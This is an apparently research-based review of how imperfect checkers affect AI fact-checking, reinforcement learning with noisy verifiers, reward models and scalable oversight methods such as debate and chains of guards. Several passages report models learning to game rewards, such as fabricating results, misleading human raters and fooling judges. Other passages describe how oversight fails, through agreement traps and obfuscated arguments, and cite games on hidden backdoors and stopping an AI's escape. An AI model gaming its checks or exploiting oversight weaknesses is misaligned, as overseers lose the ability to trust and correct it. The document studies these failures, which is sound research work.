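For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months. It used Grok to search for evidence and GPT-5-mini to write 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. They used 108,169 ratings to compare these notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same posts.

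Raters preferred the AI's notes, though not equally across the political spectrum. On a scale from 0 ("not helpful") to 1 ("helpful"), neutral and left-leaning raters both scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones. Among right-leaning raters, the advantage was only about 0.01. In Li and Bakker's main statistical model, the advantage disappears at a viewpoint score of about 0.55. Scores above 0.15 count as right-leaning.

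X displayed 13.1 percent of the AI's notes and 18.0 percent of the human ones. Timing probably explains part of the gap. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes had slightly higher scores than the human ones, and the difference in how many would be displayed was not significant.

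Raters could also give reasons for their ratings. They were more likely to credit the AI's notes with good sources and less likely to call them argumentative or biased. But among ratings that were at least partly critical, 24.0 percent called the AI's note incorrect, compared with 22.6 percent for human notes, a difference that was not significant. The AI's notes may still have contained fewer errors, since they attracted fewer critical ratings overall, but the study did not have fact-checkers verify the notes.

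Acceptance by raters with different viewpoints makes a shared partisan mistake much less likely. It does little to rule out shared nonpolitical mistakes, such as trusting a faulty statistic that both sides consider authoritative. A note can also be accurate but unhelpful. Raters called the AI's notes unnecessary more often than human ones, often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

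The absence of a note is even weaker evidence about a post. Most notes never appear, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 professional fact-checkers for *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, who said the need for consensus often delays or blocks notes on polarizing subjects. An accurate correction can therefore fail because one side rejects it. X's rules also prevent notes that confirm a post from appearing. In the sample for *Fact-check?*, users wrote 2,981 such notes, and raters marked them helpful more often than notes calling a post misleading (60.6 versus 50.0 percent).

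Grok and Community Notes sometimes reach opposite conclusions about a post. *Fact-check?* found 152 posts that Grok had judged true but that carried displayed notes, 171 in total. A model classified 98 of these notes as saying the post's main claim was false, and 64 as objecting only to something else, such as framing or missing context. For the 98, either Grok or a note approved by raters on both sides was wrong, unless the claim was ambiguous. Neither Grok's verdict nor the note's approval is enough to determine which was wrong.

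### Whether the model or the label was wrong

When a model and a human label disagree, it is tempting to assume that the model made a mistake, because the label is the answer key. How often that is true depends on how accurate each one is. Let e and v again be the error rates of the labels and the checker. For true-or-false claims with independent errors,

share of disagreements in which the label is wrong = e(1 − v) / (e(1 − v) + v(1 − e))

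With 7 percent of labels wrong, roughly what Seo and colleagues found in their collection, the share rises quickly as the checker improves:

| Checker's error rate | Disagreements in which the label is wrong |
|---|---|
| 20% | 23% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 7% | 50% |
| 3% | 71% |

When a weak checker disagrees with a label, the checker is therefore usually wrong, but when a very accurate checker disagrees, the label is worth rechecking. In about 40 percent of the tau2-bench runs, for example, GPT-4.1-mini misjudged whether the agent had handled the request. It would have been a serious mistake to attribute most of those disagreements to wrong labels.

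Ambiguous claims don't fit the formula, and they made up nearly half of the disputed items in Seo's review.

*NewsBench* describes a similar review of disputed claims in news. Its AI checker had a macro F1 of 0.69 against the experts' labels, but the experts often disagreed with each other, mostly about how strictly to judge a claim rather than about the facts. Fact-checkers then reviewed over 200 claims that the AI checker had called false and the experts had called true. In 60 percent of these cases, the checker was right or the claim was ambiguous. For example, one article said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired when some were still in force. An expert who focused on the main point might accept this claim, even though it is false as written.

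The 60 percent combines clear label errors with ambiguous claims, so the experts may have been clearly wrong much less often. In the other 40 percent, the checker raised a false alarm. The review also covered only one kind of disagreement, so it doesn't measure how often the checker accepted a claim that the experts had correctly called false. That mistake is more dangerous for someone who relies on the checker to catch errors.

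## Training a model on a checker's imperfect verdicts

An AI checker's mistakes distort the score in a test. When developers use a checker to train another model, the same mistakes can change how that model behaves.

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes a group of answers to each question, often eight or sixteen. The checker gives a reward of 1 to each answer it accepts and 0 to the rest. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. In mathematics the checker is typically a program that compares the final answer with an answer key, and in coding it runs tests.

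Programs cannot check most factual claims, so developers use AI checkers for those. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, had a language model split each response into claims and compare them with web pages. Rewarding only the share of supported claims led to short answers, because one safe fact earns a perfect score. Rewarding detail as well left another loophole. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one early model said that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The final reward therefore had three parts:

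reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

T is the number of claims, and F is the number of those claims that are supported. B is 1 if another model rates the response above one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance. On six benchmarks, the share of unsupported claims fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points, and responses contained 23 percent more supported facts.

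*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler rule: a response earns 1 if the checker finds no contradiction with the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. Training with this rule cut the rate of false claims in long answers by 39.3 percent, with almost no loss of correct claims. Both studies also used AI checkers to measure the improvement, so a mistake shared by the training and test checkers would look like progress.

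### When mistakes only slow learning

Suppose a checker accepts correct answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, and the model is right with probability q. Its average reward is

tq + f(1 − q) = f + (t − f)q

If a checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and the model gets a reward of 1 for each accepted answer, then raising the share of correct answers from 50% to 60% raises the average reward from 0.55 to 0.62. That increase of 0.07 is smaller than the 0.10 a perfect checker would give, but the model still gets more reward for answering correctly more often.

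The model can become more accurate than the checker that trains it. When half the answers are right, this checker's verdicts are correct 85 percent of the time, yet the reward is highest when the model is always right. Showing that this has happened is harder, because you can infer perfect accuracy from an average reward of 0.9 only if you already know t and f.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes training when the checker's errors are random. Let t be the share of correct answers the checker accepts, and f the share of wrong answers it accepts. Training compares each answer's reward with its group's average, so the advantage of correct answers depends on t − f. If this difference is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear, and more noise only slows this. If it is zero, the model drifts, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. When a share e of verdicts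 is wrong at random, t − f equals 1 − 2e, the same factor by which wrong labels shrink the gap between two checkers' scores.

A checker that accepts every answer can have high accuracy when most answers are correct, but a model trained on its verdicts learns nothing because correct and incorrect answers get the same verdict.

Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python programs, and its accuracy rose or fell with the sign of t − f, as predicted. Noisy rewards also lowered its score within the time available. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With t − f at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful acceptances. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which tests debate as a source of rewards,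 suggests that wrongful acceptances might be worse because they teach the model that flawed reasoning is fine, while wrongful rejections only withhold a reward.

### When training moves towards wrong answers

The formula treats all wrong answers alike. Suppose instead that the checker usually misses one kind of mistake, which the model rarely makes at first.

| Kind of answer | Share before training | Share the checker accepts |
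|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 90% |
| Wrong in an ordinary way | 39% | 20% |
| Wrong in a way the checker misses | 1% | 95% |

The checker accepts about 22 percent of all wrong answers, so t − f is high, at 0.68. But a model that always makes the overlooked mistake earns 0.95, more than the 0.90 earned by a model that is always right. Whenever a checker accepts some recognizable kind of wrong answer more often than correct ones, a model gets the highest reward by giving only that kind. Training may never produce such a model, because the reward can reinforce these answers only if the model gives them often enough. If it does, f rises during training, and an error rate measured beforehand is of little use.

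If human raters each make different mistakes at random, no kind of wrong answer gains an advantage. But if most raters trust any claim that cites an official-sounding report, a checker trained on their labels will probably accept such claims too. A model trained on that checker will then learn to cite reports, whether or not they support the claim.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained a model on decimal sums, for which a program can calculate the right answer. They introduced specific errors into the checker and measured the model's true accuracy. Random errors and systematic rejections of correct answers in one format mostly delayed learning. When the checker accepted near misses, accuracy stalled because rough answers received the same reward as exact ones.

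In other runs, the checker accepted any answer that contained a certain word. Gupta and Joshi report that with one word, the model mostly kept calculating properly, and accuracy leveled off at 64.3 percent. Another word led the model to adopt a style of answer in which it made up the result, and accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a clean checker.

The checker's initial error rate did not predict whether accuracy would collapse or level off. Accuracy could collapse when the checker accepted wrong answers on one side of the correct number, but it only leveled off when the checker accepted them on both sides, which is strictly more lenient. Presumably, under the one-sided rule, the model's answers were more likely to be accepted if it aimed toward the accepted side instead of at the correct number.

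Developers cannot detect the problem by watching the reward, which rises either way. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that even a complete record of training does not reveal whether any accepted answers are wrong, because the checker's verdicts would be the same if every accepted answer were right. They also prove that no adjustment based on the record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. Auditing some accepted answers to find the correct verdicts removes this limit. In an experiment with a language model, reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on partial audits reversed the decline.

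### How much noise training tolerates

If the checker's error rates are known, developers can adjust the reward to account for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed two ways to do so in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Gupta and Joshi report error rates for two checkers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so t − f, the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, was about 0.90. A language model used as a checker rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones, so its t − f was about 0.50.

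One correction uses both error rates, replacing each reward r with (r − f) / (t − f), where t and f are the rates at which the checker accepts correct and wrong answers. The corrected reward averages 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, but random variation is magnified when t − f is small. The other correction needs only the rate of wrongful rejection, which a small model can estimate by rechecking about a tenth of the rejected answers. When the checker wrongly rejected answers in certain formats, this correction raised the trained model's score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

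Researchers disagree about how much uncorrected noise harms training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which a Qwen model learned mathematics almost as well when the rewards for 40 percent of questions were reversed. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye reached a similar conclusion for programming in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026). Zhu and Kang take the opposite view in the title of *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026).

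| Study | Mistakes in the reward | Result compared with clean rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Reversed for 40% of math questions | 72.0%, against 75.9% |
| Plesner and colleagues | Reversed for 30% of groups of programs | About 2 points lower |
| Plesner and colleagues | Reversed for 10% of individual programs | About 4 points lower |
| Plesner and colleagues | A small language model predicts the test results | About 20 points lower |
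| Zhu and Kang | Wrong answer key for every math question | 9% lower |
| Zhu and Kang | Human errors in 62% of database questions | 5–12% lower |

Much of the conflict comes from the kind of mistake in the verdicts. For their mildest noise, Plesner and colleagues reversed the verdicts on a whole group of answers, choosing at random whether to do so each time a question came up. Training on a reversed group pushes the model the wrong way, but at 30 percent noise, 70 percent of groups still push it the right way. These results are imprecise. At 20 percent noise, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 2.9 points worse than clean training to 1.8 points better, and the result for the small language model comes from a single run.

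When the answer key is wrong for a question, by contrast, the checker makes the same error every time. It always rejects the correct answer and always accepts one particular wrong one, so t − f is negative for that question, whatever its average over the dataset. Zhu and Kang took their wrong answers from the model's own mistakes, so the model could easily find them. They also report that at least 16 percent of the supposedly wrong labels in an earlier experiment were correct, which explains why training on them had seemed nearly harmless.

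Zhu and Kang's test on database questions comes closest to the problem of human labels. They reviewed 600 examples in which people had translated ordinary questions into database queries, and corrected 372. Five models trained on the originals were less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected examples. One researcher proposed each correction and another verified it, but some of the original queries may have reflected defensible readings of ambiguous questions.

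How well training tolerates wrong verdicts also depends on the model. Lv and colleagues' Llama model collapsed with 30 percent of rewards reversed, although t − f was still 0.4. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that a Llama model's reward during training hardly changed however many labels they corrupted, but its results on new math problems got worse once half the labels were wrong. It had apparently memorized the bad labels. Qwen models coped better with noise in math and science, which featured heavily in their earlier training, but not on graph puzzles.

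Direct evidence also suggests that noise does more than slow learning. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* describes training two small Qwen models on grade-school mathematics with random errors in the rewards. Sampling many more answers per question did not close the gap with clean training. Gupta and Joshi offer a partial explanation. Developers often penalize a model for moving far from its starting point, and noise weakens the reward but not the penalty, so the model ends up closer to that starting point than it would with clean rewards.

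Claims that training tolerates many checker errors are somewhat suspect, because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. In one of them, random rewards raised a Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse. The Qwen model may have seen the test questions before, in which case its improvement is weak evidence about learning from a noisy checker.

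### Reward models and persuaded raters

Researchers studied the same failure earlier with reward models, which learn from human judgments to predict how people would rate a response. Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one fixed reward model in place of people and called its ratings "gold". They trained other reward models to imitate it, then trained a language model against the imitations. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the imitation's score went on rising. The curve has the form

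gold score = d(α − β log d)

where d measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point. The score peaks when log d = α/β − 1, and further training makes the model worse by the gold standard. The researchers could use the same α for reward models of every size, while β changed smoothly with size, so they could predict the height of the peak. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same curve fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

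Gao's design assumes that the gold standard stays reliable. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether training could mislead the human raters too. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, using rewards meant to imitate human approval. People then judged the outputs, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Training raised approval but barely improved correctness. On the story questions, people accepted 41.0 percent of wrong answers before training with one of the reward models and 65.1 percent after. For programs, the share of wrong ones they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points.

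This evidence is weaker than it first seemed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model was never given the stories. The model in training received them cut so short that about 86 to 88 percent of the questions were unanswerable. It could hardly learn to answer correctly, so the obvious alternative was to learn to sound correct. When they used full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes, accuracy rose to 72 percent and the reward no longer increased at the expense of accuracy. They tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study, and they still consider the underlying risk plausible.

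Later experiments show that a better judge doesn't always remove the problem. Egashira and colleagues cite a comparison in which language-model checkers were more accurate than rule-based ones on a fixed set of answers but produced worse models when used in training, because the models learned to exploit the checkers' weaknesses. In another experiment from Gupta and Joshi's survey, a model trained against a judge that reasons before deciding learned to fool the gold-standard judge as well.

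### Ambiguous claims and hedged answers

Unlike the questions discussed so far, some claims have no correct answer. For example, whether AmbiFC's claim "The king of Cambodia does have power" is true depends on whether influence counts as power. Suppose 60 percent of raters would call such a claim true, and the model receives a reward of 1 for matching a randomly chosen rater. Answering "true" then receives 0.6 on average, and "false" receives 0.4. Explaining that the king has influence but no constitutional power receives 0, because it matches neither label. Training therefore favors a confident "true", and more raters or longer training would only reinforce it.

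Developers could give a model a fixed reward b for answering "disputed". The model would then maximize its expected reward by giving that answer whenever neither "true" nor "false" would match more than a share b of raters. With b at 0.7, it would call a claim disputed if raters split 60–40, and true if 80% of them judged it true. However, a checker may be unable to confirm that a claim is disputed, and a model can overuse an answer that always earns a reward.

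In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) study this risk using other answers that are rewarded without a check, including "I don't know" on grade-school math problems. If a correct attempt receives reward r and the model succeeds with probability p, the average reward for attempting is pr. Training should favor attempts when pr is greater than b, the reward for the unchecked answer. Their small math model was right 70.1 percent of the time when it answered, so with r = 1, a reward above about 0.70 for "I don't know" should teach it to stop trying. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run with pr above b ended with the model no longer trying. In some runs with pr slightly below b, the model also kept trying, because its attempts improved in time.

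Rewarding the checkable answer too heavily causes a different problem. In a code-review task, models received a reward of b for calling a program correct and r for demonstrating a bug. When pr was three times b, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

Another approach is to reward a stated probability. Under the Brier score, a model that gives probability s earns 1 − (s − y)², where y is 1 if the label is "true" and 0 if it is "false". For the 60–40 claim, a model that says 100 percent earns 0.60 on average, while one that says 60 percent earns 0.76, the highest possible average.

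The choice of scoring rule matters when a model chooses both an answer and how much confidence to state in it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) compares two rewards on a toy prediction task. With a reward based on the Brier score, the model was right 34.4 percent of the time and its stated confidence was accurate. With one based on a logarithmic score, the model learned to give an impossible answer and state zero confidence in it, so it was perfectly calibrated but never right.

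Calibration also depends on keeping the raters' labels separate. If a majority vote replaces them, a 60–40 split among raters is lost and the Brier score rewards near-certainty. Even with separate labels, a reader can't tell from "60 percent" whether the evidence is thin or a word such as "power" has two meanings.

Chen, Asai and colleagues' rule leaves more room for an explanation, since a response only has to avoid contradicting the documents. An accurate account of a dispute can earn the full reward, but so can a vague answer, which is one reason they also penalized the model for moving far from its original behavior. The trained model gave 44.4 percent fewer wrong answers on PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, partly by saying "I don't know" more often. But PopQA's questions have settled answers, so the result shows more about how the model handles gaps in its knowledge than about how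 it handles disputes. A more relevant experiment would train models on claims like AmbiFC's and reward them for identifying the interpretations that divided the raters.

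## Oversight in which a weaker judge relies on stronger models

A person or small model that judges a stronger system will miss mistakes it cannot understand. Several scalable oversight methods try to fix this by letting the judge use stronger models that it has no particular reason to trust.

The simplest method is critique. One model answers a question, another points out flaws in the answer, and the judge decides whether the answer is right. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and the judge picks a winner. The three researchers hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, which would give the honest side an advantage. In a chain of oversight, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still.

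Each method relies on a verdict that nothing else in the method checks. In critique and debate, that verdict is the judge's decision, which developers can also use as a training reward. A chain has one such verdict at every link. Researchers measure how often these verdicts are right by using questions with an answer key that the judge cannot see, but people want the methods mainly for questions that have no key.

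### When a stronger model helps the judge

Most of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate worked better than consultancy when the models argued about a text the judge could not read. Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text, so some of the benefit probably came from debaters quoting evidence. Kenton and colleagues extended the tests to mathematics, programming and logic, also in 2024, and found smaller gains.

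Elasky and colleagues let the judge see the whole problem in tests on 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles. A strong model solved each problem and argued for its solution, a second copy of that model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The table shows how much debate improved the judge's macro-F1 compared with consultancy, and how often the judge had done some of its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

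| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

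In the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge often summarized the critic's objection instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and simpler instructions for the judge cut the first gain from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

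A single critique provided nearly all of the benefit, and further rebuttals changed few verdicts. In the successful pairings, a judge with a critique was about as accurate as the critic, so the judge added little ability of its own. The experiment does not show how these judges would respond to a dishonest critic, because both copies of the strong model were free to argue for what they thought was right.

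Debate can also make an AI judge worse. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue over pairs of statements, one true and one false, about technologies most people know little about. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, slightly worse than guessing.

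In the same study, debate improved human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy left it at about 50 percent. The judges started below 50 percent partly because about half of them held a false general belief about the topic. The improvement is statistically significant, but because only about 90 people judged these debates, 57.6 percent is not clearly better than chance.

### When the judge simply defers

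Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, replaced debate with a cooperative discussion. They used difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. On each turn, the models looked for the "crux", the premise or inference that made their answers differ. Each model could keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker model then read the discussion and gave a final answer.

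| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent arguments, no discussion | 57.0% |
| Cooperative discussion | 62.1% |
| Always trusting the better model in each pair | 64.6% |

Picking between the two models' answers at random would have scored 50 percent, so debate gave these judges almost no help in choosing. The judges did better with cooperative discussion, but still slightly worse than if they had always trusted one model.

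The judge also contributed very little to the discussions. The two models agreed in 607 of 619 cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their answer in 605 of those. The judge was right on about 63 percent of all the questions, so more than a third of the discussions must have ended in agreement on a wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap.

People defer too, even when they know a model is sometimes wrong. In the first of two studies in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and then discussed them with a model. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent. If they had always accepted the answers the model gave before the study, they would have scored 75 percent. Half of them had read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This half did better than the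 other half on questions the model had got wrong, but was not significantly more accurate overall.

In the second study, 106 freelancers each saw a model's answers to 48 questions and then spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. The model was again right 75 percent of the time. Participants scored 74 percent, or 73 percent if they also received the model's suggestions about what to check. Ten people who did the research without AI help also scored 73 percent.

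After doing their own research, participants were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people who expected the model to be right treated any evidence for part of its argument as support for its conclusion. A fact-checker could make the same mistake with an AI-written report in which most details are accurate.

### Chains of checkers

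In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), each link in a chain is a game between a guard and a stronger opponent that tries to evade it. The researchers rated both sides with Elo scores, which come from chess. A player who is 400 points behind should win about one game in 11. A chain works only if every guard wins, so its chance of success is

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

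where each p is one guard's chance of winning.

Splitting a large gap in ability across several links can help a great deal if the game favors the guard. Suppose the final model is 1,000 points above the first guard in general ability, each of those points is worth one point in the game, and a guard has a 700-point advantage over an equally able opponent. With one link, the first guard faces the final model directly, is 300 points behind, and wins 15 percent of the time. With six equal links, each guard is 533 points ahead of its opponent and wins 95.6 percent of the time, so the chance that all six win is 76 percent. If the game favors the opponent, one link is best, because every additional link is another chance to fail.

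Engels and colleagues then estimated the success of the best chain for four games, using results from real models, when the final model was 400 points above the first guard:

| Game | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden traitor | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI's escape in a simulated war game | 9.4% |

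Debate looks much better than the others only because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

In the debate games, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. Engels and colleagues see this as promising for oversight. But Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions did not become harder as the models improved, so the better judges may simply have known more of the answers.

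Engels and colleagues also warn that the links in a real chain may not be independent, in which case errors could compound or partly cancel. For example, if a judge overlooks a flaw in one model, that model might then overlook the same flaw in the next.

### What the hidden answer key does

These experiments used different questions, but in each case someone had already decided which answers were right.

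| Study | Questions | Source of the right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Elasky and colleagues | Programs and puzzles | Hidden tests and solutions |
| Jiang and colleagues | Expert-level exam questions | Published answer keys |
| Recchia and colleagues | Law, medicine and Lojban | Experts in each subject |
| Engels and colleagues, debate | Factual, reading and logic questions | Published answer keys |
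| Carro and colleagues | Statements about technology | The researchers, without expert review |

Researchers often use the answer key for more than scoring the judge. Carro and colleagues used theirs to give one debater the true statement and the other the false one. Jiang and colleagues used theirs to discard questions that both models had got wrong. Outside an experiment, both sides of a debate may be wrong, and the judge would have no way of knowing.

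Defenders of these methods can reply that the judge never sees the answer key, so the task is the same as judging a question that has none. Researchers use the key only to count how often the true answer wins. If it wins often on many kinds of questions, the procedure probably makes true answers more likely to win, and may continue to do so on questions that nobody can score. Elasky and colleagues chose programming and logic for this reason. They describe transfer to work that is harder to check, such as designing experiments, as an untested hypothesis.

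This is a reasonable defense, and some evidence suggests that debate can also improve training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Carro et al., 2026) presents what it describes as the first evidence that models trained through debate exploit flaws in their rewards less than models trained with ordinary AI feedback.

But the benefits of debate vary greatly even among questions with answer keys, so good results on one kind of question are weak evidence about another. Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers first test whether the critic is better than the judge at recognizing correct answers to the kind of problem they care about. This test requires an answer key for those problems.

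Debates can also expose mistakes in an answer key. On a different programming benchmark, Elasky and colleagues found tests that did not match the written task and used the debates to build a corrected version. In those cases, a person could check the objection against the task description.

### Controversial claims with settled answers

Debate may be most useful for claims that people already argue about. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) tested it on 121 claims about COVID-19. The labels came from an existing dataset in which experts had checked each claim against scientific journal articles. GPT-4o screened the claims on criteria that included whether reliable sources could verify them and whether the answers would stay the same over time. The researchers then made the final selection by hand.

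The claims were therefore controversial among the public, but the experiment treated each claim's true or false label as settled. The screening also removed some common causes of disagreement among fact-checkers, such as a lack of evidence or an answer that depends on the date.

The judges were 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. They judged claims before and after either a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or a consultancy session with one copy.

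| Judges' views | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream and skeptical judges. Rahman and colleagues emphasize that its advantage over consultancy was greater for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for skeptical ones (4.7 points), but this difference arose because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and skeptical judges more accurate.

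The two groups were also about equally accurate at the start. Many of the claims may have depended on details that a person cannot work out from their general views, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones.

A judge's confidence in a particular answer seemed to matter more. Among judges who began with a wrong answer and little confidence in it, 61.5 percent switched to the right one after a debate, compared with 33.3 percent of those who were at least 70 percent confident in their wrong answer.

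Researchers can also use debates on questions with no right answer to study what sways a judge, but they cannot measure accuracy, so they cannot tell whether debate leads to better answers on such questions. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), an earlier paper by Carro and others, used subjective questions and found that models were more persuasive when they argued for positions that matched their prior beliefs. It also found that when the debaters took turns, the one who spoke second had a significant advantage.

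### Mistakes that the final judge cannot reveal

Premise 4 is that nobody can show that a system is more reliable than the checker overseeing it. This is false when an independent answer key exists. In Elasky and colleagues' programming experiment, the strongest Qwen model solved 73.7 percent of the problems on its own, while its judge solved 65.2 percent. The judge also became more reliable when it saw a critique alongside the proposed solution, with its macro-F1 rising from 66.1 to 84.6. Hidden tests determined correctness for all of these figures, independently of the judge's opinion.

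When the judge's verdicts are the only evidence, premise 4 is much stronger. The judge cannot tell an agreement trap from agreement on the right answer. The models' stated confidence would not have been a reliable warning either. Jiang and colleagues' calibration scores imply that each of their four models reported high confidence in more than half of the cases where it switched to a wrong answer.

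A judge's confidence can help identify which verdicts are more likely to be correct. When Carro and colleagues kept only the verdicts in which human judges were at least 75 percent confident after a debate, accuracy rose from 61.3 to 74.0 percent. Developers could use confidence to decide which verdicts to review first, but they would still need an answer key to measure how accurate the confident verdicts are.

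Adding more judges may not expose a mistake, because AI judges share many errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries made up of copies of one Qwen3 model, so even an unlimited number of copies would count as little more than one independent judge.

Discussion among judges can spread a mistake. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss their verdicts. Judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5 percent of the time, but a wrong one only 8.6 percent of the time. Panels of different models did better, with minority judges giving up correct answers 11.1 percent of the time and wrong ones 27.8 percent of the time. However, even a diverse panel has no dissenting judge if every member makes the same mistake.

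### Whether narrower disputes are easier to judge

The best argument against premise 4 in cases without an answer key is that a judge may not need to evaluate a whole answer. Suppose an answer has ten steps and a judge is right about each one 95 percent of the time. If its errors are independent, it will judge all ten correctly only about 60 percent of the time. But if two debaters agree on nine steps and dispute one, the judge only has to decide that one, and is right 95 percent of the time. The overseen system could then be reliable on problems that the judge could not solve alone.

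Debate depends on the honest debater finding the faulty step in an opponent's argument and explaining it in terms the judge can follow. A dishonest debater may be able to construct an argument whose flaw is too hard to pinpoint. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem and have proposed more elaborate forms of debate to reduce it.

Some evidence supports the argument from narrower disputes. In the pairings that succeeded in Elasky and colleagues' study, critics gave judges something specific to check, such as an input that would make a program fail. A judge can work through one input without understanding the whole program. Fact-checkers who disagree about a claim can still agree on important steps, as Snopes and PolitiFact did about salaries in the pay-raise case.

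But none of these experiments measured whether raters who disagree about whole claims agree more often about the individual steps. Jiang and colleagues' method comes closest because it looks for the crux of the disagreement, but the strong models usually settled the dispute themselves and the judge accepted the result. There is also some evidence that narrower questions can remain difficult. Im and a colleague, for example, often disagreed about customer-service agents even though they judged each run on three separate questions.

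Correct steps also do not guarantee a good answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines solutions that reach the answer to a science problem by a shortcut. For example, every step may be correct when a model finds a number by repeatedly narrowing a range instead of doing the analysis the problem was meant to test. When the researchers used a step-by-step checker to find such shortcuts, only about 42 percent of the solutions it flagged contained one.

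Splitting a claim helps least when the disagreement is about what the claim means. AmbiFC's claim that the king of Cambodia has power can be divided into three parts:

1. The constitution gives the king no political power.
2. The king has influence.
3. Influence counts as power.

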